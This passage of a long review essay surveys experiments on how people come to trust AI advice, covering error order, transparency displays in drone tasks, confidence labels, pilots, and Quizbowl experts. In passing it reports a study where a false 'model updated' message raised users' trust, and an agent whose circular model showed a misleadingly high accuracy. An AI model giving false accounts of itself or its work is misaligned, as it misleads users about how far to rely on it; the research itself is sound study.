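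The small recovery among those who saw errors first is better evidence. An expert who kept a simple tally would have gone from 0 to 47.5 percent, almost as far as the other expert fell. The delta rule, which gives recent cases more weight, would predict an even larger recovery.

Still, these participants may not have been irrational. A system that is wrong more than half the time does not deserve much trust, and one participant wrote of becoming "surer that my distrust was the appropriate response". When the system started giving correct answers, participants had no way to know whether it had improved and deserved more trust, or whether the errors had come early by chance and continued distrust was sensible.

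It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. After the last image, the experienced participants' estimates of accuracy still depended on the order. But on a longer trust questionnaire given at the same point, the effect of order fell just short of statistical significance and did not differ clearly between experts and novices.

The two orders were as extreme as possible. Randomly shuffling the 40 images would put all 21 errors first about once in 131 billion tries. Real systems sometimes fail many times in a row, for example when a hospital installs a new scanner that produces images unlike those in the training data. But most users see errors mixed with correct answers, and the experiment had no comparison group that did. Its results still suggest caution about studies that begin with a run of correct advice, as the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did, because an expert's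 trust may depend on those early answers.

### Later tests of error order

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of experts and novices. The closest is *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), which tested how the order of errors affected 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn a box around a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

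In the first experiment, the box was in the right place in 24 of 40 images. For one group, accuracy rose from 40 percent in the first half to 80 percent in the second. For another it fell from 80 to 40 percent, and for a third it stayed at 60 percent. Afterwards, the three groups rated the system's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically, with averages between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

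The three groups behaved slightly differently. When the system's box was wrong and the face was hard to find, participants' final boxes overlapped with the system's by 19 percent in the group that saw most errors early, and by 24 percent in the other two groups. Early errors seem to have made people a little less willing to accept the system's answer when they were unsure of their own.

These participants needed no special knowledge to recognise a face, and on easy images they placed the box quite accurately. Like the experienced participants in the insect study, they could spot many errors, yet early errors barely affected their ratings. This may be because the ordering was milder, since even the worse half of the session included correct boxes. The timing of the ratings may also matter, because Pesenti and colleagues collected them only at the end, and the order effect in the insect study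 was also weaker on the final questionnaire. Or perhaps entomologists react more strongly to a wrong identification than members of the public do to a misplaced box. The experiment by Pesenti and colleagues makes it less likely that early errors do lasting damage to trust in general, but it doesn't settle how they affect experts' trust.

Trust may depend on what people do about an error as well as when they see it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) involved two members of the insect study's team. In one experiment, some participants only marked whether a system had detected an object correctly, while others also had to correct the box it had drawn. Those who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. It made no difference whether they believed the system was learning from their corrections.

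Both groups had to judge every answer, so the difference probably wasn't due to one group noticing more errors. Correcting an error may make it count for more. When Honeycutt and colleagues used a more subjective task, choosing the words that best identified the topic of a text, correcting errors had no such effect. This could matter for experts, because organisations often ask them to correct an AI system's output, and doing so may lead them to underrate the system.

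The same experiments also show that perceived accuracy can drift even when actual accuracy stays constant. All groups thought the system was getting worse in the object-detection task and better in the text task. The insect study had no group that saw errors evenly mixed, so it is hard to know how much of the change it found came from a similar drift.

### Judging an adviser by agreement

A person who can't verify an answer may still have an opinion about it and can notice whether an adviser agrees. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 volunteers which of two boxes contained more dots. The volunteers gave an answer and a confidence rating, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, and could then revise their answer. Half were told whether their answers were correct. Even those who weren't told learned to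 distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones.

With only two possible answers, and if the user and the adviser make their mistakes independently, they will agree this often:

agreement = u × a + (1 − u)(1 − a)

Here u is the user's accuracy and a is the adviser's. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. If the adviser is right 80 percent of the time, a user who is right 90 percent of the time will agree with it in 74 percent of cases, and a user who is right 70 percent of the time will agree in 62 percent. A user who is only guessing will agree half the time, however accurate the adviser is.

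A less skilled user who relies on agreement would therefore underrate a good adviser, whereas the novices in the insect study overrated a bad one. This may be because people in the dot task had to answer before hearing the advice, so any disagreement counted against the adviser. A computing student who has never heard of a metalmark butterfly has no answer to compare with the system's and may just assume the system is right. If this is right, asking novices to answer first would reduce their trust in AI advice, but it wouldn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

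Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people also use their own confidence to judge an adviser. Disagreement lowers their trust a lot when they are sure of the answer, and less when they are unsure. This should help experts if they are more often right when they feel confident. It fails when the user and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes, because the user will overrate an adviser that agrees with their wrong answers.

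The agreement formula also helps explain the results of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which students discussed two-choice questions with a chatbot. The researchers picked difficult questions, which a separate group of students got right only 47 percent of the time. At that level, an assistant that is always right would agree with a user's first answer 47 percent of the time, and one that is always wrong would agree 53 percent of the time, so the user could learn almost nothing by comparing answers. The consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48 percent of the time without outcome feedback and 21 percent of the time with it.

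### Using familiar cases to judge unfamiliar ones

Most users are experts in some parts of a task and novices in others. A general practitioner may recognise a common rash but not a rare one, and could use an AI system's answers about the common rash to decide whether to believe it about the rare one. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested whether people do this.

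Half of the 300 participants judged an AI system's identifications of animals, some familiar (cats, dogs) and some obscure (the markhor, a wild goat). The other half judged identifications of shapes, some ordinary and some invented for the study, with names such as "Pyrangle". Participants said whether they thought each identification was accurate and were not told whether they were right. They correctly judged 99.7 percent of the identifications of familiar shapes and 90.4 percent of those of familiar animals. On unfamiliar items they were right about half the time, no better than chance.

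Participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer on an unfamiliar item if the AI had just been right about a familiar one. The odds of accepting it were about 1.6 times as high in both tasks, so someone who would otherwise accept half of such answers would accept about 62 percent. Because the same people judged both kinds of item, differences between experts and novices in personality, training or attitudes to AI can't explain the result.

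This supports the error-spotting account. People who knew nothing about an item did not trust the AI blindly when they had other evidence about it. The novices in the insect study had less evidence, although they could probably recognise a few errors on the easier images.

Judging a system by its familiar answers works only if it is about as accurate on the unfamiliar ones. A similar habit misled people in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, where an assistant was much better at some tasks than others. AI systems can also fail on things people find easy and succeed on things they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then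 bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams made no significant difference, as bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to reduce trust more. Perhaps they do for specialists, since the participant who called the insect errors "scandalous" seems to have objected to their seriousness as well as their number. But drawing diagrams requires little expertise, so this experiment can't show whether experts and novices differ in this way.

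### Regaining trust

Pareek and colleagues also changed the AI's accuracy over time, from 80 percent for the first ten items to 20 percent for the next ten and back to 80 percent for the last ten. When accuracy dropped, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. This is a small decline for a system that had gone from mostly right to mostly wrong, but participants could recognise the errors on only half of the items.

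Before the last ten items, most participants saw a message from the AI. The message was an apology, a denial of fault, a promise to do better, or an announcement that the underlying model had been updated. The rest saw no message. Better accuracy alone restored only part of the lost trust. The update message raised trust the most. Ratings were about 0.7 points higher than with no message in both tasks, and higher than at the start of the experiment. The promise made little difference, and the denial left trust lowest of all.

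The AI was equally accurate in all these groups and had not been updated, so the extra trust came from the message alone. A notice about an update looks like transparency, and a true one could give people a good reason to reconsider their distrust. But people who can't check the AI's answers would have difficulty finding out whether the notice is true.

The second experiment by Pesenti and colleagues is consistent with this result. Participants completed a session in which the system was right 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time, and then read that the model was being updated. In the next session, which was the same for everyone, the three groups agreed with the system and trusted it about equally. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update. However, all participants saw the message, so the groups might have converged without it. Nobody seems to have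 tested whether such a message would restore the trust of experts who had lost it because of early errors.

### Experts who don't look

In the insect study, participants had to judge every answer before they could continue. At work, people can accept an AI system's output without examining it, in which case their knowledge doesn't help them notice errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to work with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that didn't record who had left.

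Without guidance, the agent made up the missing information from some of the data and then used the same data to predict it. The resulting model appeared to be more than 90 percent accurate, but this circularity made the figure meaningless. Two of the eight experts noticed the flaw in their model, and none of the novices did. On questions about their own model and data, experts scored 51 percent on average and novices 22 percent.

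But three of the eight experts scored zero. One had handed the whole task to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. In the formula above, s depends on both what a person knows and whether they check the work. Checking also takes time. Participants who understood their work well had completed only 30 percent of it on average, compared with 76 percent for the others.

People who had trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results afterwards, although their work was no better. The experts in this group also tended to start with more trust in AI than the novices, although experts are usually thought to be more sceptical. Ma and colleagues counted people's use of AI for data work as part of their expertise, so experience with the tools may partly explain the experts' higher trust. The figures are rough because there were only 20 participants, but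 they suggest how an expert could come to trust a system as uncritically as a novice does. An expert who trusts it enough to stop checking will no longer see the errors that would lower that trust.

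## Drone missions and the effect of transparency on beginners

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compared a sparse display with a detailed one, whereas everyone in the insect study saw the same explanations. In the experiment, 131 undergraduates chose vehicles for simulated missions. Each completed 100 missions with each display and learned after every mission whether the recommender had been right. The results show fairly clearly how transparency affects beginners who receive outcome feedback. But the experiment included no experts, so it cannot show whether transparency brings experts and novices closer together.

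### Choosing between two vehicles

Every mission offered two uncrewed vehicles that could reach a search area by land, water or air. The better choice depended on how long each vehicle would take, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Lower numbers were better for all three factors, but the factors' weights changed from mission to mission. In an easy mission, one factor might have 80 percent of the weight, while in a hard one, two factors might have 45 percent each. Hazards on the map, such as rain, changed a vehicle's numbers only if they lay on its path.

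The recommender presented one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and the student had 25 seconds to choose. Plan A was the better vehicle in 75 missions out of 100. In the other 25, the recommender had missed a hazard, miscalculated a hazard's effect, or done both.

Before the main task, the students watched a 20-minute lesson and practised on 20 missions without the recommender. They chose correctly about 83 percent of the time, better than the recommender's 75 percent. An average student would probably have done worse by accepting every recommendation than by ignoring them all.

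### How an error became visible

In an invented mission, arrival time carries 80 percent of the weight. The map shows 20 minutes for an aircraft and 26 for a ground vehicle, but a storm on the aircraft's path adds 14 minutes. The aircraft would therefore take 34 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice if the other numbers are close. The recommender doesn't account for the storm and proposes the aircraft.

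The low-transparency display showed only how much weight the recommender gave to each capability, using taller table rows for heavier weights. To catch the error, a student would have to notice the storm, add 14 to 20 and compare the result with 26.

The high-transparency display added bar graphs of the recommender's scores. Symbols above each bar showed which hazards the recommender had counted, with the amount it had added or subtracted for each. In the invented mission, the map would show a storm on the aircraft's path, but the aircraft's bar would have no storm symbol. If the recommender had counted the storm but got its effect wrong, the graph might show +4 where the map showed +14. In both cases, the student could find the error by comparing the map with the graph.

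Beginners can make this comparison without knowing anything about drones, whereas the insect overlays were of little use to someone who didn't know the species. If transparency can help beginners detect errors at all, it should do so in the drone task.

However, the recommender could make a mistake and still give correct advice. In a tenth of the missions with correct advice, it made an error too small to change which vehicle was better. The researchers included these missions so that students could not simply reject Plan A whenever they saw a mistake.

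### Sensitivity and bias

Students accepted more of the correct advice with the detailed display. The researchers used signal detection theory to find out whether the students had become better at judging advice or just more willing to agree.

The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the student with an impression of how good it looks. Correct recommendations usually look better than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The theory treats them as two bell curves of equal width and assumes that the student accepts everything above a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means that the student leans towards agreeing. Both follow from the hit rate and the correct rejection rate:

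d′ = z(hit rate) + z(correct rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) − z(correct rejection rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. With the sparse display, students who saw no confidence labels had a hit rate of 0.85 and a correct rejection rate of 0.72. Since z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.72) is 0.58, d′ is 1.62 and c is −0.23. The table gives the same calculation for both displays.

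| Students without confidence labels | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.36 |
| Advice followed | 71% | 75% |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 87% |

The published averages are slightly different because the researchers calculated d′ and c for each student and then took the mean. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.79 to 2.18, which means students became better at telling right advice from wrong. Bias (c) went from −0.23 to −0.40, which means they also became more inclined to agree.

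Students' sensitivity rose, but so did their bias towards agreeing, which explains why they did not reject more of the wrong advice. If sensitivity had risen to 1.95 while bias stayed at −0.23, the hit rate would have been 89 percent and the correct rejection rate 77 percent. The stronger bias removed the 4-point improvement on wrong advice and added 2 points on correct advice. Overall accuracy would have been nearly the same either way, at 86 or 87 percent. But an unchanged bias would have been much better when accepting a bad recommendation could lead to a death and rejecting a good one wastes only a few minutes.

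"Bias" sounds like a fault, but some lean towards agreeing is sensible when most of the advice is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best cutoff is:

best c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the share of advice that is correct. When p is 0.75 and a student's d′ is 1.95, the best c is −0.56. The students' c was −0.36 even with the detailed display, so they agreed less readily than they should have to be as accurate as possible. The extra agreement is a problem only if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

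Alternatively, the detailed display may have made correct advice easier to confirm, because everything on the graph matched the map, without making wrong advice easier to recognise. Only the hit rate would then rise, and the formula would still show a change in bias even if students had not become more willing to agree. Time pressure probably does not explain why students missed errors, since correct decisions with the detailed display took an average of 10.7 of the 25 seconds available.

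### Trust, and what the students may have learned

The students rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5 after each set of 100 missions. Among those without confidence labels, trust was 2.29 with the sparse display and 2.58 with the detailed one. Both figures are below the midpoint, although the same students followed the advice in more than 70 percent of missions. The researchers did not ask for an answer before showing the advice, so students may often have agreed with it without relying on it much.

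The recommender may have made students more accurate only when they could see its calculations. They scored 84 percent in practice without it, 82 percent with the sparse display and 87 percent with the detailed one. The comparison with practice is rough because the practice missions were few and came first. The sparse display may have saved time, as decisions took 14.0 seconds in practice and 11.9 seconds with the recommender's help.

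Two hundred missions with outcome feedback would be enough to study learning, but the published results are averages over 100 missions at a time, so they don't show whether students learned the recommender's reliability faster with the detailed display or kept some advantage from it after switching to the sparse one. The feedback told students about every error with either display, but the detailed one could help them learn why errors happened, for example that the recommender sometimes overlooked a hazard, and so what to check next time.

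### Why confidence labels did not help overall

About half of the students also saw a "somewhat confident" or "highly confident" label with each recommendation. They had learned that advice with these labels was right 60 and 90 percent of the time, respectively, which matched its actual accuracy. They accepted more advice and decided faster when the recommender was highly confident, but on average they were no more accurate than students without labels.

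| Display and label | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, "somewhat" | 85% | 74% | 81% |
| Low transparency, "highly" | 89% | 62% | 86% |
| High transparency, "somewhat" | 89% | 75% | 83% |
| High transparency, "highly" | 93% | 67% | 90% |

The last column, calculated from the other two and the number of missions of each kind, helps explain why. A student who accepted every highly confident recommendation without checking it would have been right on 90 percent of those missions. Students who checked the recommendations using the sparse display were right on 86 percent, so checking lowered their accuracy overall. With the detailed display, checking made almost no difference.

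The formula for the best cutoff leads to a similar conclusion. When the recommender was somewhat confident, the students' average bias was −0.23, very close to the best value of −0.22. When it was highly confident, their bias shifted in the right direction but by much too little, to −0.53 when the best value was −1.22. This calculation is approximate because each student saw only five wrong high-confidence recommendations per display.

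Even if the students had used the labels ideally, accepting every highly confident recommendation and handling the rest as they did, their overall accuracy would have risen by only about 2 points with the sparse display and not at all with the detailed one. They would also have accepted every highly confident recommendation that was wrong.

Confidence labels can help more when they separate good advice from bad more sharply. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for handling aircraft icing. That aid was right 89 percent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 percent when it was low. Pilots who saw its confidence followed less bad advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Some said they rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good rule for that aid but would have been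 a bad one for the drone recommender. The difference between pilots and students may therefore have little to do with expertise.

### Less checking when a system is usually right

An earlier experiment from the same research group, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), used a similar task to test how transparency works with more and less reliable recommenders. It gave 193 students and community members 120 missions each. The recommender was reliable in 65 percent of missions for some participants and 90 percent for others. Everyone could see its final scores, but only half could see which hazards it had counted and how it had adjusted for them. Participants also had to say whether the recommender's information was accurate, and they scored a hit only if they got this right and chose the right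 vehicle.

The extra information raised the hit rate from 88 to 94 percent and helped most with the less reliable recommender. It almost eliminated the gap in hits between that recommender and the better one. Participants could now check the calculation, so they no longer had to judge a correct recommendation by the system's poor record.

Participants again had more trouble with wrong advice. Among those who could see the full calculation, participants with the less reliable recommender rejected 76 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 65 percent for those with the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the calculation less closely when the recommender was usually right. If so, transparency would be least useful for catching a good system's rare errors, because users would have little reason to check its calculations.

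This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The broader test for an interaction between transparency and reliability found no clear effect on correct rejections. Each person with the better recommender saw at most 12 pieces of wrong advice. The researchers didn't track where participants looked, so they can't rule out that some studied the graph and misunderstood it. They had told one group that errors might be relatively common and the other that the recommender was highly reliable, so any difference in checking could come from those instructions as well as from experience.

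Participants trusted the more reliable recommender more, rating their trust at 3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one. Transparency did not change how much they trusted the system, but those who could see the calculation made better use of its advice.

### Telling users to check

A system could remind people to check the information in front of them if they stop looking at it. Tatasciore and Loft (2025), in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, tested such a reminder in another version of the drone task. All participants used both a low- and a high-transparency display. Half of them also received trust calibration feedback, which, whenever their trust was inappropriate, told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Unlike outcome feedback, this feedback is about the user's own trust.

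High transparency again improved accuracy, trust and decision time. The reminders did not improve accuracy or make transparency more useful. The researchers had thought the two might reinforce each other, since a display that makes checking easy should help someone who has just been reminded to check.

One possible reason is that people were reminded to be careful but not told what they had overlooked. A student who doesn't understand the graph will not find the error by looking at the graph for longer. The students may also have already been checking about as well as they could. Still, the result counts against the idea that beginners accept bad advice mainly because nobody has told them to be careful.

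Letting users choose how much transparency they get doesn't seem to help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that people were no more accurate when they chose the level themselves than when it was fixed. Experts may know better than beginners when to look more closely, but showing this would require testing both groups.

### Warning users about limits in advance

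These displays all explained individual recommendations. Another approach is to tell people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 members of the British public and an AI system that checks photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

Each person judged 15 cases. For each photograph, they saw a melanoma score, a map of the image regions that had influenced the AI, and a reliability score, which showed how familiar the AI was with images of that kind. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was. They did not have to decide whether to follow the prediction, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

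Five groups each received a different introduction. One group saw no example predictions. Three others each saw two examples, with one group seeing two confident predictions, another two unconfident ones and the third one of each. The last group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

The group that received this warning trusted the system more than the group that saw no examples, with an average rating of 73 compared with 67. It also gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy, at 75 compared with 69. Perhaps people took the admission as a sign of honesty, or felt that they understood the system better.

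To measure calibration, Ventura and colleagues calculated how far each person's ratings were from six benchmarks, such as the accuracy of the predictions the person had seen. The warned group's calibration differed from that of the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. On a general trust questionnaire, the two groups' calibration did not differ once the researchers accounted for people's earlier attitudes to AI. The effect of the warning is therefore inconsistent. It also may not come from the warning alone, because the warned group had seen two examples as well, and its trust ratings did not differ clearly from those of the groups that saw only examples.

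For the case-by-case trust ratings, the cases people saw explained 31 percent of the variation in calibration, compared with 3 percent for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were, but part of the effect may come from how calibration is calculated. Someone who rates everything at 70 will be perfectly calibrated on a set of cases where the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and 20 points off on a set where it is right half the time, without having noticed anything. The cases explained only 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

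Calibration did not appear to improve over the 15 cases, but the experiment was a weak test of learning. The statistical models of calibration over time did not produce reliable results, so the researchers left them out. Participants also never found out whether a prediction was right. Most members of the public can't recognise a melanoma from a photograph, so they were no better able to learn from the AI's errors than the novices in the insect study. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, by contrast, people learned to correct for a misleading AI in 50 trials because they saw every outcome.

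The skin-lesion study offers a little evidence about domain knowledge. Before the introduction, participants took a five-question test on the signs of skin cancer, and their scores did not predict how much they trusted the AI. But everyone then watched a lesson on the same signs, and knowing a checklist is much less than having a dermatologist's expertise. Familiarity with other AI systems for detecting skin cancer, which is closer to tool experience, was associated with slightly lower trust in individual predictions.

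### Pilots, nuclear operators and navigators

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft list their choice of participants as a limitation, because experts probably differ from novices in motivation and cognitive skills. They point out that studies with professionals in more realistic settings have generally also found that transparency improves performance.

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016) recruited 12 airline pilots for *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, 11 of whom had more than 10,000 flying hours. Each pilot worked through six scenarios at a simulated ground station, finding an alternative airport for each of six aircraft in every scenario. A NASA planning system recommended a runway. At the lowest level of transparency, it gave no reasons. At the middle level, it added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, and at the highest level it also explained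 that figure with details such as the weather on the route.

The pilots' trust was lowest when the system gave no reasons for its recommendations and highest when it gave the full explanation. Without reasons, they checked the weather reports or landing charts for more than 60 percent of recommendations, compared with 28 to 44 percent when they saw either a probability or the full explanation. The full explanation reduced checking no more than the probability did, so the probability alone seems to have been enough to produce the drop.

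How much the pilots looked for alternatives depended on the risk. When the system reported a good chance of landing, they explored other options for about 38 percent of aircraft, compared with 74 percent when it gave no figure. When the reported chance was poor, they explored other options about three-quarters of the time at every level of transparency. They seem to have believed the system's risk estimate, but not that it had found the best airport.

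Pilots accepted between 73 and 95 percent of the recommendations, depending on the condition. The paper's summary reports that agreement rose with transparency, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 12 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

It is hard to say whether the pilots were right to check less, because every recommendation was the best available according to the system's own calculations, so they had no wrong advice to reject. The pilots were also only partly experts. They knew a great deal about landing aircraft, but they were new to the planning system and were playing the role of a ground operator, a job that does not yet exist.

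In a study of nuclear plant control, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that transparency helped people working with automation of individual plant components. They did not find the same benefits in their third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures itself. In that situation the operator supervises a series of actions and steps in if necessary, rather than accepting or rejecting one recommendation at a time.

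In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They examined how transparency affected the navigators' understanding of the situation, workload and performance. None of these is a measure of trust or of how well someone tells good advice from bad. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite the study when they urge caution about adding transparency to tasks where decisions are urgent.

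### What can be compared

| Study | Participants | Wrong advice | Trust with more transparency | Behaviour with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 students | 25% of missions | Higher | Accepted more correct advice, rejected no more wrong advice |
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 students and community members | Some missions | No change | Accepted more correct advice, rejected no more wrong advice |
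| Ventura and colleagues | 418 members of the public | Some cases | Higher after a warning than with no examples | Not measured |
| Sadler and colleagues | 12 airline pilots | None by the system's own standard | Higher | Checked less, no clear change in agreement |

Trust rose with transparency for both the students and the pilots, so expertise does not seem to prevent this effect. The sizes of the two increases can't be compared because the studies used different scales, displays and tasks. The behavioural results are even harder to compare, because the drone researchers measured how much wrong advice students accepted but not how much they checked, while Sadler and colleagues measured checking but gave the pilots no wrong advice.

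The drone experiment gives accuracy only for novices, who scored 82 percent with the less detailed display and 87 percent with the detailed one. Showing that transparency narrows the gap in accuracy between experts and novices would also require experts' accuracy on the same missions with each display. The gap would narrow if trained drone operators gained less than about 5 points from the detailed display, and widen if they gained more. They might gain less because they could already do the calculation quickly, or more if they knew which of the recommender's mistakes were serious.

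If the operators checked less, as the pilots did, they could also start to miss errors they would otherwise have caught. The gap would then narrow because the experts had become worse. Researchers have given the same explanations to experts and novices in quiz games and chest X-ray reading, but the drone experiments leave these possibilities open.

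## Quiz games played by experts and novices with AI teammates

The drone experiments had no experts to compare with the beginners. Researchers at the University of Maryland have studied both groups using Quizbowl, a trivia game. A moderator reads a question that starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and any player can press a buzzer to interrupt and answer. In an example from *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), a question about *King Lear* opens with a minor character and ends by asking for the Shakespeare play about an aging king. Players have to decide after every word whether they know enough to answer (*What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, 2019).

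A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one costs five. If p is a player's chance of being right, the average return from buzzing is:

expected points = 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

Buzzing scores better on average than staying silent when the player has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Waiting for another clue raises that chance but gives an opponent time to answer first. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) cites an estimate that the average player buzzes after 65 percent of the question and is right 60 percent of the time, which works out to an average of 4 points per buzz. Researchers can measure how a player uses an AI's help by how early the player answers and how often the answer is right.

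### A quiz computer that showed its evidence

In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) recruited experts from an online Quizbowl forum and novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After dropping people who had answered very few questions, they had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. All 160 questions were new to the Quizbowl community.

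Each player had a computer teammate but decided alone when to buzz and what to answer. The computer searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the text most similar to the clues so far, giving rare words more weight, and answered with the subject of that text. It searched again after every four words of the question.

The researchers switched three kinds of help on and off at random, which gave eight combinations, including one with no help. The first listed the computer's ten best guesses with their scores. The second showed evidence, meaning passages from the texts that the computer had matched. The third highlighted the words in the question that also appeared in those passages.

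Experts benefited most from highlights and novices from evidence. Experts gained something extra from seeing both together, but novices did not. For novices, combining the guess list with the evidence helped less than the sum of their separate effects. Overall, experts' accuracy depended less on the computer's help than novices' did.

Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that experts know when they can look away from the question and can tell whether a passage is relevant. That might explain why only experts gained from the combination, but not why evidence was the best single aid for novices. A simpler reason may be that the evidence panel also shows the computer's top guess, as it does in the example the researchers published. Someone who has never heard of the Lualaba River learns little from seeing its name highlighted, but can copy "Congo River" from the panel.

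The ranking for novices is also uncertain because they gave few answers. The statistical model had about 200 coefficients, including one for every player and every question, with only about three novice answers per coefficient, compared with ten for experts. The expert data are weaker than their size suggests because seven people each answered all 160 questions, supplying more than half of the experts' answers.

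### Equal boldness, unequal accuracy

Without help, novices buzzed much later than experts. With explanations, they buzzed about as early as experts but were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much and played too boldly for their skill. Experts did not become significantly bolder, but they reached correct answers earlier.

The gap in points between experts and novices can widen even when novices start buzzing as early as experts. Suppose that without help, an expert buzzes halfway through the question and is right 75 percent of the time, while a novice waits until 80 percent of the question has passed and is right 60 percent of the time. The expert averages 6.25 points per buzz and the novice 4. With explanations, both buzz halfway through, and the expert is right 80 percent of the time and the novice 55 percent. They now average 7 and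 3.25 points, so the gap has grown from 2.25 points to 3.75.

These numbers are invented, and the real effect on novices' scores is hard to work out. The statistical model compared answers that players gave at the same point in a question. Explanations helped in that comparison, but it leaves out any accuracy the novices lost by buzzing earlier.

Answering earlier may be a reasonable response to good advice rather than a sign of too much trust, and novices did get more questions right early on. Players saw the computer's help before giving an answer of their own, so the researchers couldn't count how often a novice gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

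One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. The computer's evidence was a passage about Henry David Thoreau's refusal, and three experts who saw it gave the correct answer, "Civil Disobedience", before the halfway point. No expert without the evidence answered correctly until 72 percent of the question had passed.

On another question, three experts rejected the AI's correct guess, Copernicus, although the evidence supported it. The clue mentioned a book whose preface was by someone else, and the matching passage stated that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that the word "not" confused the players. If so, these experts knew enough to be sceptical but misread the explanation under time pressure.

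### Novices who played alone

Experts played against one another, so an expert who waited could lose the question to an opponent. Novices played alone and earned the same ten points for a correct answer however late they gave it. They had to answer at least 20 questions and finish with a positive score, which they could do with seven correct answers out of 20 (70 points minus 65). A novice who wanted to finish quickly could have buzzed as soon as the computer showed a plausible answer. Novices' early buzzing may therefore reflect impatience as well as trust.

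Competition could also explain why different explanations helped each group. Reading a passage takes time, which matters more when an opponent may buzz at any moment. Highlights appear inside the question, so a player can see them without looking away. Experts might have preferred evidence too if they had played alone.

The no-help condition hid both the computer's guesses and the reasons for them, so novices who went from no help to full help gained both at once. In the drone experiments, by contrast, the recommendation was always visible and only the amount of detail varied. We therefore can't tell from the quiz study how much of the novices' boldness came from transparency and how much came from having an answer to copy.

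The computer is also old. In May 2019, four former *Jeopardy!* champions beat the Maryland group's quiz system, QANTA, by 190 points to 160. Carroll reports that on a recent set of questions, the system was right 70 percent of the time and human players about 55 percent. Trusting the newer system will lead a novice to a wrong answer less often.

Explanations have also changed. The passages in the 2019 study were the actual source of the computer's answer. A large language model explains its answer by generating more text, which may not describe how it reached that answer.

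### Explanations chosen for each player

In a follow-up study, *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) kept the computer's best guess visible at all times, which separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice. The newer guesser used BERT, a neural language model. Twenty experts again played against one another, and 20 crowdworkers again played alone.

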